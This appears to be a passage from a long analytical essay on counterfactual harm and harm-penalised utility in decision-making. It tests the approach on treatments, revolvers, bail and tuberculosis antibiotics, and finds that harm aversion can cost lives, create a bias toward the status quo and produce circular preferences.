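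The two treatments from the paper by Richens and colleagues show how large the cost can be. Suppose a new version of treatment 2 causes fewer allergic reactions, so that 15% of patients are allergic to it instead of 20%. Now 85% survive on treatment 2. Half of the allergic patients would have lived untreated, so it harms 7.5%. Treatment 1 still has a survival rate of 80% and harms nobody. The harm-penalised utility of treatment 2 is

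0.85 − 0.075λ

which is below 0.8 for any λ above two thirds. An agent with λ = 1 therefore gives treatment 1, and five more patients in every hundred die. Treatment 1 saves 12 patients whom treatment 2 would have killed, but it loses 17 whom treatment 2 would have cured.

The agent's choice can lose more lives as λ grows. The next table shows how low the allergy rate has to fall before the agent switches to treatment 2. The loss is greatest just above that rate, where the agent still gives treatment 1.

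| λ | Allergy rate at which the agent switches | Highest cost per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.0% | 1.0 lives |
| 2/3 | 15% | 5 lives |
| 1 | 13.3% | 6.7 lives |
| 2 | 10% | 10 lives |
| 10 | 3.3% | 16.7 lives |

A very small λ works almost as a tie-breaker and leads to few extra deaths, but values large enough to make an agent noticeably careful can lead to many.

Before treatment, the patients don't know whether they are robust, resistant or allergic, so each faces a 20% risk of death on treatment 1 and a 15% risk on treatment 2. If they care only about surviving, they all prefer treatment 2. The harm-averse agent overrides that preference in order to protect them from harm.

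A defender of harm aversion can reply that the deaths are not morally equal, because the doctor causes some of them and the disease causes the others. A positive λ expresses this distinction, so counting all deaths equally assumes that λ should be zero. The reply is fair, but it does not explain why patients should accept a higher risk of death for the sake of that distinction.

### Whose preference the penalty represents

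Patients could hold the preference themselves. In the journal version of their paper, Mueller and Pearl write that individuals may weigh benefit and harm differently, while a policy maker may care only about the average effect. Their example drug saves 10% of people and kills another 10%. Someone whose relative recovered on it may take it, believing it is safe for them too, while someone whose cousin died on it may refuse.

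But these two people differ in what they believe about their own risk. A utility maximiser with the same beliefs would make the same choices, so the example gives no reason to count a death from the drug as worse than a death from the disease. Some patients may feel that it is worse, but a doctor can ask them and doesn't need to impose one value of λ on everybody.

The more common defence is that the preference belongs to the doctor. Bordley (2009), in *The Hippocratic Oath, Effect Size, and Utility Theory*, proposes that physicians choose the treatment most likely to produce an outcome at least as good as an untreated patient's, which is itself uncertain. This rule gives the physician a utility function that may differ from the patient's.

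Whether Bordley's rule favours treatment 1 depends on which untreated patient we use for the comparison. If we compare patients with themselves, treatment 1 leaves everyone at least as well off as no treatment, while treatment 2 does so for only 92.5%. But Bordley suggests estimating the chance of being at least as well off with a measure similar to those that compare a random treated patient with a random untreated one. The treated patient then does worse only if they die and the untreated patient lives. The probability of this is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for treatment 1 and 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 for treatment 2, so the physician gives treatment 2. With only two outcomes, this version of the rule always favours the treatment with the higher survival rate. It therefore protects the principle without causing extra deaths, but it doesn't express harm aversion in the sense of Richens and colleagues.

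Ben-Michael and colleagues suppose that a doctor gains u_g by treating a patient whom the treatment saves, and loses u_l by treating one whom it kills. They interpret "do no harm" as requiring u_l to be greater than u_g. The harm-penalised utility has this form, with u_g = 1 and u_l = 1 + λ. They compare the doctor's position to the trolley problem, in which a driver whose brakes have failed can carry on and kill five people or turn onto another track and kill one.

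The comparison is weaker than it looks. The person on the other track gains nothing if the driver turns, and can reasonably object to dying for the sake of the five. But before anyone knew who was allergic to treatment 2, the patient who turns out to be allergic had the same chance of being cured by it as everyone else, so it was a reasonable choice for that patient too.

Sarvet and Stensrud also doubt that medical ethics supports the asymmetry. Withholding a drug from someone it would kill saves a life, and so does giving it to someone it would cure. They argue that when outcomes are uncertain, ethicists usually judge doctors by a standard of due care. A doctor meets that standard by giving a treatment that trials have shown to be no worse than the alternative, even if the treatment kills a few people who would have lived on the alternative.

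*First, do no harm* also has less authority than its fame suggests. According to *The Application Matters* (2026), a blog post on the debate, the phrase doesn't appear in the Hippocratic Oath, and one historian of the phrase traces it to the seventeenth-century English physician Thomas Sydenham. A Hippocratic text does tell doctors "to help, or at least to do no harm". The post interprets this as a commitment to each patient, which includes letting patients weigh the risks by their own values. It also quotes the physician Louis Lasagna, who thought that following the advice literally would deny everyone important treatment.

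On this reading, a doctor who withholds the better treatment from a patient who wants it violates the duty, regardless of the coupling. A defender could answer that professionals may set their own limits, just as a surgeon may refuse an operation that a patient requests. But a surgeon usually refuses because the operation is bad for the patient, whereas treatment 2 offers the best chance of survival.

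Strzalecki (2026), in *Hippocratic utility and Status Quo Bias*, accepts the ethical motive for the asymmetry but thinks it applies to few decisions. Suppose a drug from 1926 saves 10% of patients and a new one saves 20%. If the old drug is the default and harm has enough weight, the doctor keeps prescribing it. If chemists had discovered the drugs in the opposite order, the same doctor would prescribe the better one. Strzalecki can't believe that a doctor who wants to do no harm would let the choice depend on which drug was discovered first. He adds that worries about the new drug's unknown side effects are legitimate, but should be modeled as uncertainty about outcomes.

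He thinks there may be a case for harm aversion when the default is to do nothing, but even that case is unstable. If the patient is likely to go home and take the old drug without a prescription, doing nothing amounts to choosing the old drug, and he thinks the doctor should prescribe the new one. He asks why the answer would differ if the patient goes home and takes nothing. Hospitals may also have a legal motive for harm aversion, because the family of a treated patient who dies may find it easier to sue. That motive favours doing nothing, whatever the patient takes at home. But then λ should reflect the cost of lawsuits relative to the value of a life, and it no longer represents concern for patients.

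The asymmetry is easier to defend outside medicine. Koch and colleagues describe a judge who can release an arrested person or set cash bail, which may lead to detention. Suppose 83% of people commit no new crime if released, and 86% commit none under bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of people but leads to one for another 12%. A judge could reasonably release people despite the higher rate of rearrest, because bail burdens the person arrested largely for the benefit of the public. Release could also maximize an ordinary utility function that subtracts a fixed amount whenever bail is set. But the people who bear the harm can't be expected to want the risk, as in the trolley problem and unlike in the choice between treatments 1 and 2.

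## Two revolvers: what harm means when the outcome is due to chance

The percentages in the bail example come from a thought experiment about guns, in which harm aversion leads to a choice almost nobody would make. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, imagine a player who must pull a trigger once. The usual revolver has one bullet in six chambers, but the player may switch to one with a single bullet in seven chambers, which lowers the risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7.

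Each player has one potential outcome for each gun, and Gelman and Mikhaeil assume that the two are independent. Of every 42 players, we should then expect:

| | Lives with seven chambers | Dies with seven chambers |
|---|---|---|
| Lives with six chambers | 30 | 5 |
| Dies with six chambers | 6 | 1 |

The switch "saves" 6 players in 42 and "kills" 5. Suppose we count a rescue as 0.5 and a killing as −1, so that killing weighs double. The value of switching is then 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so under this rule the player should keep the more dangerous gun.

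The harm-penalised utility does the same. With the six-chamber gun as the default, switching has an expected benefit of 6/42 and an expected harm of 5/42. The agent switches only if 6 is greater than (1 + λ) × 5, so it refuses the safer gun for any λ above 0.2.

The agent may also turn down a much safer gun. When the outcomes are independent, the ratio of benefit to harm equals the odds of dying with the default gun divided by the odds of dying with the alternative. An agent with λ = 1 therefore switches only if the odds of dying at least halve, from 1 to 5 down to 1 to 10, which requires at least eleven chambers. It turns down a ten-chamber gun, even though that gun would cut the risk of death from 17% to 10%.

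The agent would even refuse to swap its gun for an identical one. The swap saves 5 players in 36 and kills another 5 in 36. By Richens and colleagues' definition, the swap is strictly harmful, because keeping the old gun gives the same chance of survival and harms nobody.

### Comparing chances instead of outcomes

An ordinary utility function would pick the safer gun, but it would also give up the principle of doing no harm. Gelman and Mikhaeil look for a way to keep both. They replace each player's two fixed outcomes with two chances of survival, 5/6 with the old gun and 6/7 with the new one. Statisticians call these stochastic potential outcomes. The rule now compares the chances, finds a gain, and counts it at half its size:

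0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84

The result is positive, so the player switches. Under harm-penalised utility, the harm of switching is max{0, 5/6 − 6/7} = 0, so the agent switches whatever the value of λ.

The first version of the rule compares each player's two outcomes and then averages over luck, whereas the second averages over luck before comparing. The order makes no difference for an ordinary utility function, but it does for a rule that treats gains and losses differently.

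Gelman and Mikhaeil don't want to average first in every case. They describe a snakebite that is fatal without an antidote. The current antidote fails only in the 1/6 of people with a certain genetic condition, and a new one fails only in the 1/7 with an unrelated condition. Nobody knows which patients have which genes, and there is time to try only one antidote. The table for the two guns fits this case exactly, but here the 5 patients in 42 who would die with the new antidote and survive with the old one are people with a particular gene. Gelman and Mikhaeil think a harm-averse rule can make sense here, perhaps out of respect for people's control over their own lives.

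But fixed traits alone don't settle whether to treat an outcome as random. In another of Gelman and Mikhaeil's examples, a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and could arrange to lose those whose number is divisible by 7 instead. Each customer's outcome is fixed in advance, but the two groups don't differ in any way that anyone cares about. They say it could make sense to treat these outcomes as random too.

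They also describe a mixed case, in which some patients have migraines and others have headaches that respond to a drug with some probability. Suppose each group is half of the patients. The old drug relieves no migraines and 80% of the other headaches, while a new one relieves 30% of migraines and 60% of the other headaches. If we average within each group and then compare, the new drug has a benefit of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and a harm of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent with λ above 0.5 keeps the old drug, although the new one would relieve 45% of patients instead of 40%.

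This is close to the concept of group harm that Sarvet and Stensrud defend, except that the doctor doesn't need to be able to tell who belongs to which group.

### Which description fits a medical treatment

In the two-treatment example, the deaths that treatment 2 causes are of the snakebite kind, because they occur in patients who have an allergy. Suppose instead that treatment 2 kills through a complication that has a 20% chance of striking any patient, and that survival without treatment is also a matter of chance. Either treatment then raises every patient's chance of survival from 50% to 80%. If we average first, neither treatment harms anyone, and a harm-averse agent has no reason to prefer treatment 1.

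The doctor couldn't learn from any trial of survival rates which explanation is true. With a headache drug, the doctor could treat the same patient several times and see whether the result varies, but this is impossible once a treatment has killed the patient. The outcomes of most treatments probably depend on both the patient's traits and luck, in unknown proportions.

The measured harm then depends on where we draw the line between the two. In the headache example, suppose we learn that two unrelated genes decide which of the non-migraine headaches each drug relieves. Now 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of that group are patients whom the old drug would have relieved and the new one does not, so the harm across all patients is 0.16 instead of 0.10. Each drug's success rate in each group has not changed. Gelman and Mikhaeil accept this dependence and suggest thinking of it as "a feature rather than a bug",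 because it makes people state which parts of a problem they regard as open to control.

A patient seems to have less reason to care whether the outcome depends on luck or on unknown genes. Snakebite victims don't know their own genes, so they have the same reason to want the safer antidote as the player has to want the safer gun. The difference doesn't change the patient's chances, though it could matter to a doctor who minds having sacrificed a particular kind of person.

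### The reply from the bail hearing

Koch and colleagues use their bail example to defend the original rule. The numbers for release match those for the six-chamber gun, and the numbers for cash bail match those for the seven-chamber gun, yet a judge could reasonably choose release. Koch and colleagues conclude that the apparent absurdity comes from using this utility function in this setting, and that ordinary utility functions are open to the same complaint. For example, a utility function that subtracts a penalty of more than 1/42 for switching also tells the player to keep the six-chamber gun. Such a penalty makes sense when switching has serious drawbacks, but not when the choice is between two revolvers.

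This defence carries less weight in medicine, where the patient both runs the risk and stands to gain.

Their objections to the remedy are stronger. The original rule is defined only for outcomes of 0 and 1, and many formulas agree at those values but differ between them. If p₀ and p₁ are the chances of survival with the old and the new gun, three such formulas give three different answers.

| Rule applied to the chances | Value of switching |
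|---|---|
| 0.5 for any gain, −1 for any loss | 0.5 |
| Half the size of a gain, or the full size of a loss | 1/84 |
| 0.5 · (1 − p₀) · p₁ − p₀ · (1 − p₁) | −1/21 |

The third formula again leads to the advice to keep the worse gun. Koch and colleagues attribute the first formula to Gelman and Mikhaeil, but Gelman and Mikhaeil use the second in their own calculation. They also state their rule as a comparison of two utilities, which points to the second formula. But a doctor who starts from a list of values for the four kinds of patient would still have to choose a formula, and that choice could determine the treatment.

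Koch and colleagues also object that the remedy removes the asymmetry it was meant to keep. With the first two formulas, switching has a positive value exactly when p₁ is greater than p₀. The agent therefore always takes the option with the higher chance of survival, as an ordinary utility maximiser would, even though losses count double. They prove a more general result of this kind for choices between two actions, and show that the remedy can break one of the standard axioms of expected utility theory.

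The objection succeeds when all the variation in outcomes is due to chance. In the headache example, the asymmetry remains because the doctor must choose one drug for two groups with different chances. But the harm-averse doctor still relieves fewer patients.

The remedy depends on the decision to average first, not on the outcome being due to chance. Koch and colleagues point out that the fixed and random descriptions give the same overall frequencies, so one could also average first in the snakebite case and recommend the new antidote. The decision to average first therefore needs a moral reason rather than a physical one.

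### Whether "would have lived" has an answer

Suppose the player uses the six-chamber gun and dies. Nobody spun the other gun's cylinder, so there may be no fact about where its bullet would have stopped, and therefore no fact about whether the player would have lived.

A structural causal model always specifies what would have happened under a different action, because its noise term fixes the result of every action. Pearl defends these models by treating the noise as representing real details we don't know, such as a patient's physiology and history. Dawid replies that in many cases no such details exist, and that it is then meaningless to talk about what would have happened.

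*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) proposes a compromise. Beckers agrees with Dawid that the hidden details may not exist, and argues that chance can appear even in a fundamentally deterministic world. In one of his examples, X can be any whole number from 1 to 100 and Y always equals X. A model that records only whether X is at most 40 cannot predict Y. Adding another variable could formally restore determinism, but Beckers requires variables to represent real properties that can vary separately, and he argues that no suitable one exists here.

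Beckers rejects the obvious reply that the model should record X itself. He argues that nobody has a criterion for choosing the right variables that doesn't assume what it is supposed to show. He adds that people use concepts such as "civil war" and "inflation" in causal claims although nobody has decided how they relate to microscopic facts. The example depends on his strict conditions for variables, but it makes determinism hard to take for granted in medicine, where records are coarse.

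Beckers still assigns probabilities to counterfactuals where chance remains. His rule keeps the actual result of the chosen action and draws a new result for the other action from that action's own distribution. The player who died using the six-chamber gun would have had a 6/7 probability of surviving with the other gun. Under this rule, the potential outcomes are independent once a model includes every cause of the outcome, so their joint distribution follows from their individual distributions. Beckers notes that Dawid himself once suggested assuming this independence.

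A model that includes every cause would be hard to build for a patient. Beckers expects to find such models mainly for systems that people have built, such as computer programs and manufacturing processes.

His rule makes the question about the gun meaningful but doesn't improve the harm-averse answer. The harm of switching is again 5/42, and an agent with λ above 0.2 again keeps the worse gun. The pill and the placebo from the start of the argument show how odd this kind of harm is. If every patient has a 50% chance of recovery with either one, the pill "harms" 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of patients, even if it contains only sugar.

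### Bounds on harm when traits and luck both matter

Watson and Beckers extend the approach to patients with unknown traits. A patient's traits determine the probability b of recovering with treatment and the probability c of recovering without it. Whether the patient recovers is then due to chance. The probability that treatment harms the patient is c · (1 − b), and the expected harm is the average of this product over all patients.

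If we assume nothing about the traits, we gain nothing over the deterministic models. Some patients could have chances of exactly 0 or 1, and Watson and Beckers prove that every coupling is then still possible. The gain comes from assumptions that make little sense in a deterministic model. One of them, stochastic monotonicity, is the assumption that treatment never lowers anyone's chance of recovery, so b is at least c for every patient. This is weaker than assuming that treatment never harms anyone, because a patient whose chance rises may still fail to recover with treatment when they would have recovered without it.

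Watson and Beckers apply the idea to the drug that raises men's survival from 21% to 49%, but they use different survey figures, which leave the harm uncertain. As before, the break-even λ is the gain in survival divided by the largest possible harm.

| What the doctor relies on | Largest possible harm | Treats if λ is below |
|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 21% | 1.33 |
| Trial and survey | 16% | 1.75 |
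| Both, and treatment never lowers anyone's chance | 11.5% | 2.44 |
| Both, and treatment never harms anyone | 0% | no limit |

A doctor with λ = 2 can justify treatment based on the third row, but not on the first two. The new assumption can lower the upper bound by up to half.

The same method applied to a treatment that raises survival from 50% to 80% gives a largest possible harm of

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 14%

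compared with 20% without the assumption. In the population that reaches this figure, 30% of patients survive only if treated. The other 70% have a 5/7 chance of survival whether or not they get the treatment. All of the harm falls on this second group, whose prospects the treatment doesn't change. They merely have one piece of luck instead of another.

Watson and Beckers recognise part of this problem. They say that once luck plays a role, almost no treatment has zero harm, so a λ chosen with fixed traits in mind will be too strict. They suggest lowering λ and using the harm of an ineffective treatment as a benchmark. Lowering λ helps, but with any positive value the agent still can't swap a revolver for an identical one. To count the harm from allergies but not from spins, the agent would have to subtract the harm due to luck, which requires knowing how much of the outcome is due to luck.

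### What the impossibility proof loses

Theorem 4 depends on pairs of populations with the same survival rates but different couplings, such as A and B. If Dawid is right that there is no fact about what would have happened, then A and B are two descriptions of the same patients, and neither treatment is the harmful one. This doesn't refute the theorem, but it means the theorem doesn't apply to these patients.

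If we follow Beckers instead, and only luck separates patients in the same context, the survival rates determine the coupling. Treatments 1 and 2 both have a harm of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and A and B can't both exist. For patients who care only about survival, even a fixed objective can then be safe. Let J be 1 for survival and 0 for death, minus a tiny amount for any action other than the default. The agent departs from the default only when this raises the survival rate, and it picks the action with the highest rate. Under independence, that action also has the least harm of all the non-default actions, so J is never strictly harmful. Theorem 3 still holds, because an agent that maximises survival alone is indifferent to swapping one gun for an identical one, and the swap still counts as needless harm.

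However, a weak assumption is enough to restore the proof, because an outcome shift can be of any size. If the agent could ever meet a population in which unrecorded traits such as allergies decide who lives, A and B are possible again and the proof holds.

The traits don't have to fully determine whether a patient survives. Suppose every patient's chance of survival is between 10% and 90%, with or without treatment. For a treatment that raises survival from 50% to 80%, the bounds of Watson and Beckers then put the harm between 6% and 14%, instead of between 0% and 20%. One such treatment could still harm 6% of patients and another 14% in one population, with the two figures reversed in a second population. No one could distinguish these populations by a trial of survival rates.

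## Three tuberculosis treatments: can harm-averse choices be consistent?

Most of the medical examples so far have only two outcomes, life and death. When there are several possible states of health and more than one drug, a rule for avoiding harm can lead a doctor to prefer treatment A to B, B to C, and C to A. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, show this with an invented example about latent tuberculosis, an infection that hasn't yet made the patient ill.

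The doctor can give nothing, strong antibiotics or weak antibiotics. The strong ones cause nausea, so half the patients don't complete the course, and their infections become resistant. The weak ones have no side effects but usually fail to clear the infection, which also leads to resistance. The table ranks the six possible outcomes from worst to best and gives the probability of each.

| Rank | Outcome | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
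|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Death within a year | 1/6 | – | – |
| 2 | Tuberculosis resistant to strong antibiotics | – | 1/2 | – |
| 3 | Tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics | – | – | 5/6 |
| 4 | Latent tuberculosis | 5/6 | – | – |
| 5 | Full cure, with side effects | – | 1/2 | – |
| 6 | Full cure, without side effects | – | – | 1/6 |

Suppose the doctor adopts a new treatment whenever at least as many patients would do better on it as would do worse. An example with six typical patients, whose outcomes are given as ranks, shows what goes wrong with this rule.

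| Number of patients | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Four of the six patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and four do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But four do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. This population comes from an appendix by Sawant and Stensrud, with one correction. The appendix lists weak antibiotics as curing the patients in the third row, which would make the cure rate one half instead of one sixth.

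The same problem arises under any coupling. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. A hospital that tested strong antibiotics against no treatment, and then weak antibiotics against strong ones, could follow the rule both times and leave most of its patients worse off than if it hadn't treated them.

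A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they prefer X to Y and Y to Z, they also prefer X to Z. The doctor's preferences are not transitive. The standard worry about such preferences is the "money pump", in which someone pays a small fee each time they switch to an option they prefer, and eventually returns to their original option with less money.

Giving harm extra weight stops the doctor from switching treatments in a circle only if a patient who loses counts more than twice as much as one who benefits. This is because, at every switch, twice as many of the six patients benefit as lose.

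### Counting patients or adding up losses

Sawant and Stensrud cite Richens and colleagues among those who define harm this way. But the harm-penalised utility differs from the doctor's rule in two respects, and either difference alone removes the circle.

One difference is that it measures how much each patient loses. If we use the ranks as utilities, switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics gains one point for each of four patients and loses two points for each of the other two. The gains and losses both total 4, as they do in the other two comparisons. They must be equal because all three options have an expected utility of 3.5, and benefit minus harm always equals the difference in expected utility. Sawant and Stensrud themselves attribute the circle to ignoring size, since their rule treats a patient who escapes death the same as one who escapes only side effects.

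The other difference is that Richens and colleagues measure every action against one default. Each action then has a single score, so the ranking can't be circular. Even counting the patients harmed would let the doctor rank the three options. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics harm two of the six patients and weak antibiotics harm four.

To calculate the harm-penalised utility, suppose that the outcomes under the three options are independent and that no treatment is the default. Strong antibiotics harm patients who would have stayed at rank 4 but fall to rank 2, and weak antibiotics harm those who fall from 4 to 3. The expected harms are

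5/6 × 1/2 × 2 ≈ 0.83 for strong antibiotics

5/6 × 5/6 × 1 ≈ 0.69 for weak antibiotics

The scores are then 3.5 for no treatment, 3.5 − 0.69λ for weak antibiotics and 3.5 − 0.83λ for strong ones. For any λ above zero, the agent prefers no treatment to weak antibiotics and weak antibiotics to strong ones, so its preferences are not circular. Strong antibiotics harm fewer patients than weak ones (42% against 69%), but they rank last because each patient they harm loses twice as much.

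The ranking of the two drugs does depend on the coupling. In the six-patient population, both have a harm of 0.67. In another population with the same trial results, weak antibiotics are more harmful than strong ones, at 0.83 against 0.67. The agent is consistent in each population, but it can't tell from the trials which ranking is right.

### A default that moves with standard care

Sawant and Stensrud measure harm against the current standard of care, which changes when a hospital adopts a new treatment. If the default of the harm-penalised utility changes in the same way, and outcomes are again independent, the expected harms are as follows.

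| Action | Default: no treatment | Default: strong antibiotics | Default: weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Strong antibiotics | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Weak antibiotics | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0 |

All three options have the same expected utility, so the default scores highest in every column for any λ above zero. The same was true when Treatment 1 or Treatment 2 became standard care. The agent doesn't cycle through the treatments because it never switches away from the default.

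An agent with a moving default can't cycle in other cases either. It leaves the default only if the gain in expected utility is larger than λ times the harm. Harm is never negative, so every move raises expected utility, and no series of moves can return the agent to its starting point. If each move carries a fee, the gain has to cover that as well, so the agent is safe from the money pump.

The drawback is a preference for the status quo, which can be strong. Suppose we change the share of patients that strong antibiotics cure, and the rest still develop resistance. On the scale of ranks, a utility maximiser prefers the antibiotics to no treatment if they cure more than 50%. With λ = 1, a hospital that gives no treatment adopts them only if they cure more than 68%, while a hospital that already gives them stops only if they cure less than 31%. At any cure rate in between, the two hospitals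 would keep treating their patients differently, even if the patients were identical and both hospitals had the same concern about harm.

The order in which drugs become available can also change which one a hospital adopts. On a second utility scale from Sawant and Stensrud, the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10. The expected utility is then about 4.2 for no treatment, 5 for weak antibiotics and 6 for strong ones. With λ = 1 and independent outcomes, a hospital that gives no treatment will adopt strong antibiotics if it can choose between both drugs. If weak antibiotics become available first, it adopts those, and they become the new default. Strong antibiotics then have a harm of 1.08 relative to that default, which is more than the one point of expected utility they would add, so the hospital keeps the weak ones.

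Economists have studied similar preferences. *Reference-dependent subjective expected utility* (Sugden, 2003) presents a theory in which people judge an action both by its final outcomes and by how these compare with a reference point, which may be uncertain. A restricted version separates people's attitudes to outcomes from their attitudes to gains and losses, and rules out cycles of choice under weak additional assumptions. The harm-penalised utility has a similar structure, with the default as the reference point and an extra weight of λ on losses.

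*Taste uncertainty and status quo effects in consumer choice* (Loomes, Orr and Sugden, 2009) uses a theory of this type to explain why consumers stick with what they have. The consumers in its model don't know how much they will enjoy each option, and they weigh gains and losses differently. Some of their attachment to the status quo may fade as they gain experience of the market. A hospital's attachment could fade too if doctors learned to predict who would do badly on a new drug. But years of giving everyone the same drug wouldn't teach them that, because they would never see how the same patients did on the other one.

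### Preferences over what could have happened

Koch and colleagues defend counterfactual utilities against the charge of inconsistency in a more general way. They start from the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which sets out four conditions, or axioms, for preferences between uncertain prospects:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two prospects.
- Transitivity: the preferences contain no circles like the doctor's.
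- Independence: someone who prefers one prospect to another still does so after mixing each, in the same proportion, with the same third prospect.
- Continuity: if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, then some mixture of P and R is better than Q, and some other mixture is worse.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if they rank prospects by the expected value of some utility function.

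In the usual version of the theorem, a prospect is a probability distribution over actual outcomes. Koch and colleagues apply the theorem to more detailed prospects, which specify both the action and the outcomes that the same person would have under every available action. They conclude that an agent's preferences over these prospects satisfy the axioms if and only if the agent maximises the expected value of some counterfactual utility. This utility is unique except for the choice of its zero point and unit. The harm-penalised utility is one example once its default is fixed, so an agent that maximises its expected value satisfies all four axioms over these prospects.

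Even the doctor who counts patients becomes consistent in this sense. Giving strong antibiotics to patients who would otherwise get nothing is now a different prospect from giving them to patients who would otherwise get weak ones. Suppose a prospect's score is the share of patients who do better on it than on the alternative. In the six-patient population, the option the doctor chooses scores 2/3 in each of the three comparisons, and the option the doctor rejects scores 1/3. The three chosen prospects therefore tie for first and the three rejected ones tie for last, so the ranking has no circle.

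The mathematics is right, but redescribing the options doesn't help the patients. A hospital that moves from nothing to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to nothing has returned to its starting point. Calling "nothing" a different prospect at each stage explains how the doctor's preferences can satisfy the axioms, but it doesn't give the hospital a reason to make the moves.

### Two ways back to actual outcomes

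Koch and colleagues discuss two ways to turn preferences on the larger space into preferences over treatments with given distributions of actual outcomes. They call these "projections".

In the menu-dependent projection, only the options currently on offer affect the choice. The doctor's pairwise comparisons work this way, and they can form a cycle. Koch and colleagues give a simpler example with three lotteries, each paying one of three equally likely amounts. Lottery A pays 2, 4 or 9, lottery B pays 1, 6 or 8, and lottery C pays 3, 5 or 7. If the lotteries are independent, A pays more than B with probability 5/9, B pays more than C with probability 5/9, and C pays more than A with probability 5/9. Someone who always picks the lottery that will probably pay more therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

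Regret theory is a special case of this projection, because its reference point is the rejected option and so changes with every pair. Koch and colleagues restate a result from economics about decision makers who use the same utility function for every pair and ignore the order of the options. These decision makers' choices are transitive under every possible coupling only if an ordinary utility function of actual outcomes would lead to the same choices. If the rejected option's outcome affects their choices in a way that no such function could reproduce, those choices may form a circle.

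Loomes and Sugden's *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* extends the theory to choices among more than two actions. It shows that, under this extension, people with circular preferences between pairs of actions don't cycle for ever, and a money pump can't bankrupt them.

The context-dependent projection avoids circles by giving each option a single value, which takes account of every option on a fixed list, including those not currently on offer. Koch and colleagues consider this the natural approach to the tuberculosis example, since the doctor wants the best of three treatments. That seems right when all three are available from the start. But hospitals often have to compare one new drug at a time with standard care, so Sawant and Stensrud's setup isn't artificial.

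The context-dependent approach can also lead to odd choices, because a treatment the doctor wouldn't give can change which of the other two the doctor prefers. Suppose the doctor scores each treatment by how many of the other two it would beat for the same patient. If the outcomes are independent, the average scores are 1.11 for no treatment, 1.00 for strong antibiotics and 0.89 for weak ones, so the doctor prefers no treatment to strong antibiotics. If weak antibiotics are no longer an option, the preference reverses, because strong antibiotics beat no treatment for 58% of patients.

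The harm-penalised utility with a fixed default has a milder form of this problem, because the default is the only other option that can affect a comparison, though it does so even when nobody would choose it. Suppose the law requires doctors to treat every case of tuberculosis. On the scale of ranks, with no treatment as the default and independent outcomes, the agent still prefers weak antibiotics to strong ones because of how each drug compares with no treatment, which the doctor can't choose.

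Neither projection guarantees that preferences over actual outcomes satisfy the independence axiom. The agent that refuses to swap its revolver for an identical one is an even simpler example of a departure from ordinary expected utility.

### Consistent choices and good ones

The theorem counters the claim that counterfactual utilities are incoherent, but it rules out very few preferences. An agent with a negative λ, which seeks out harm, also satisfies the axioms on the larger space, as does the player who keeps the more dangerous revolver. A proof of consistency doesn't address the objection that harm aversion leads to more deaths, because that objection is about which preferences a doctor should have.

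A doctor's consistent choices also don't reveal how averse to harm the doctor is. Koch and colleagues show that choices within a single population can't separate values from beliefs about the coupling. A doctor who refuses to give a drug may think that it harms many patients, or may think that it harms few and mind those cases more. The theorem separates the two by also using people's rankings of treatments across different populations, such as one policy in one city against a different policy in another, but doctors rarely face such choices.

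Sawant and Stensrud recommend expected utility, which gives a transitive ranking once somebody has chosen a utility scale. But transitivity doesn't determine the scale. Their second scale puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last. A third, which values the six outcomes at 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, reverses that order. They note that a suitable scale can produce any order of the three treatments without changing the order of the outcomes.

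Patients can help settle this question, because the scale describes how much they mind nausea, resistant infection and the risk of death. *The Application Matters* suggests that statisticians should perhaps estimate the benefits and risks more accurately and leave the trade-off to the patient, in discussion with the doctor, instead of optimising treatment decisions themselves. A patient with latent tuberculosis would then hear that doing nothing carries a one in six risk of death within a year, and that strong antibiotics offer an even chance of a cure but otherwise lead to a resistant infection. Those figures come directly from the trials and are the same whichever treatment is the default.
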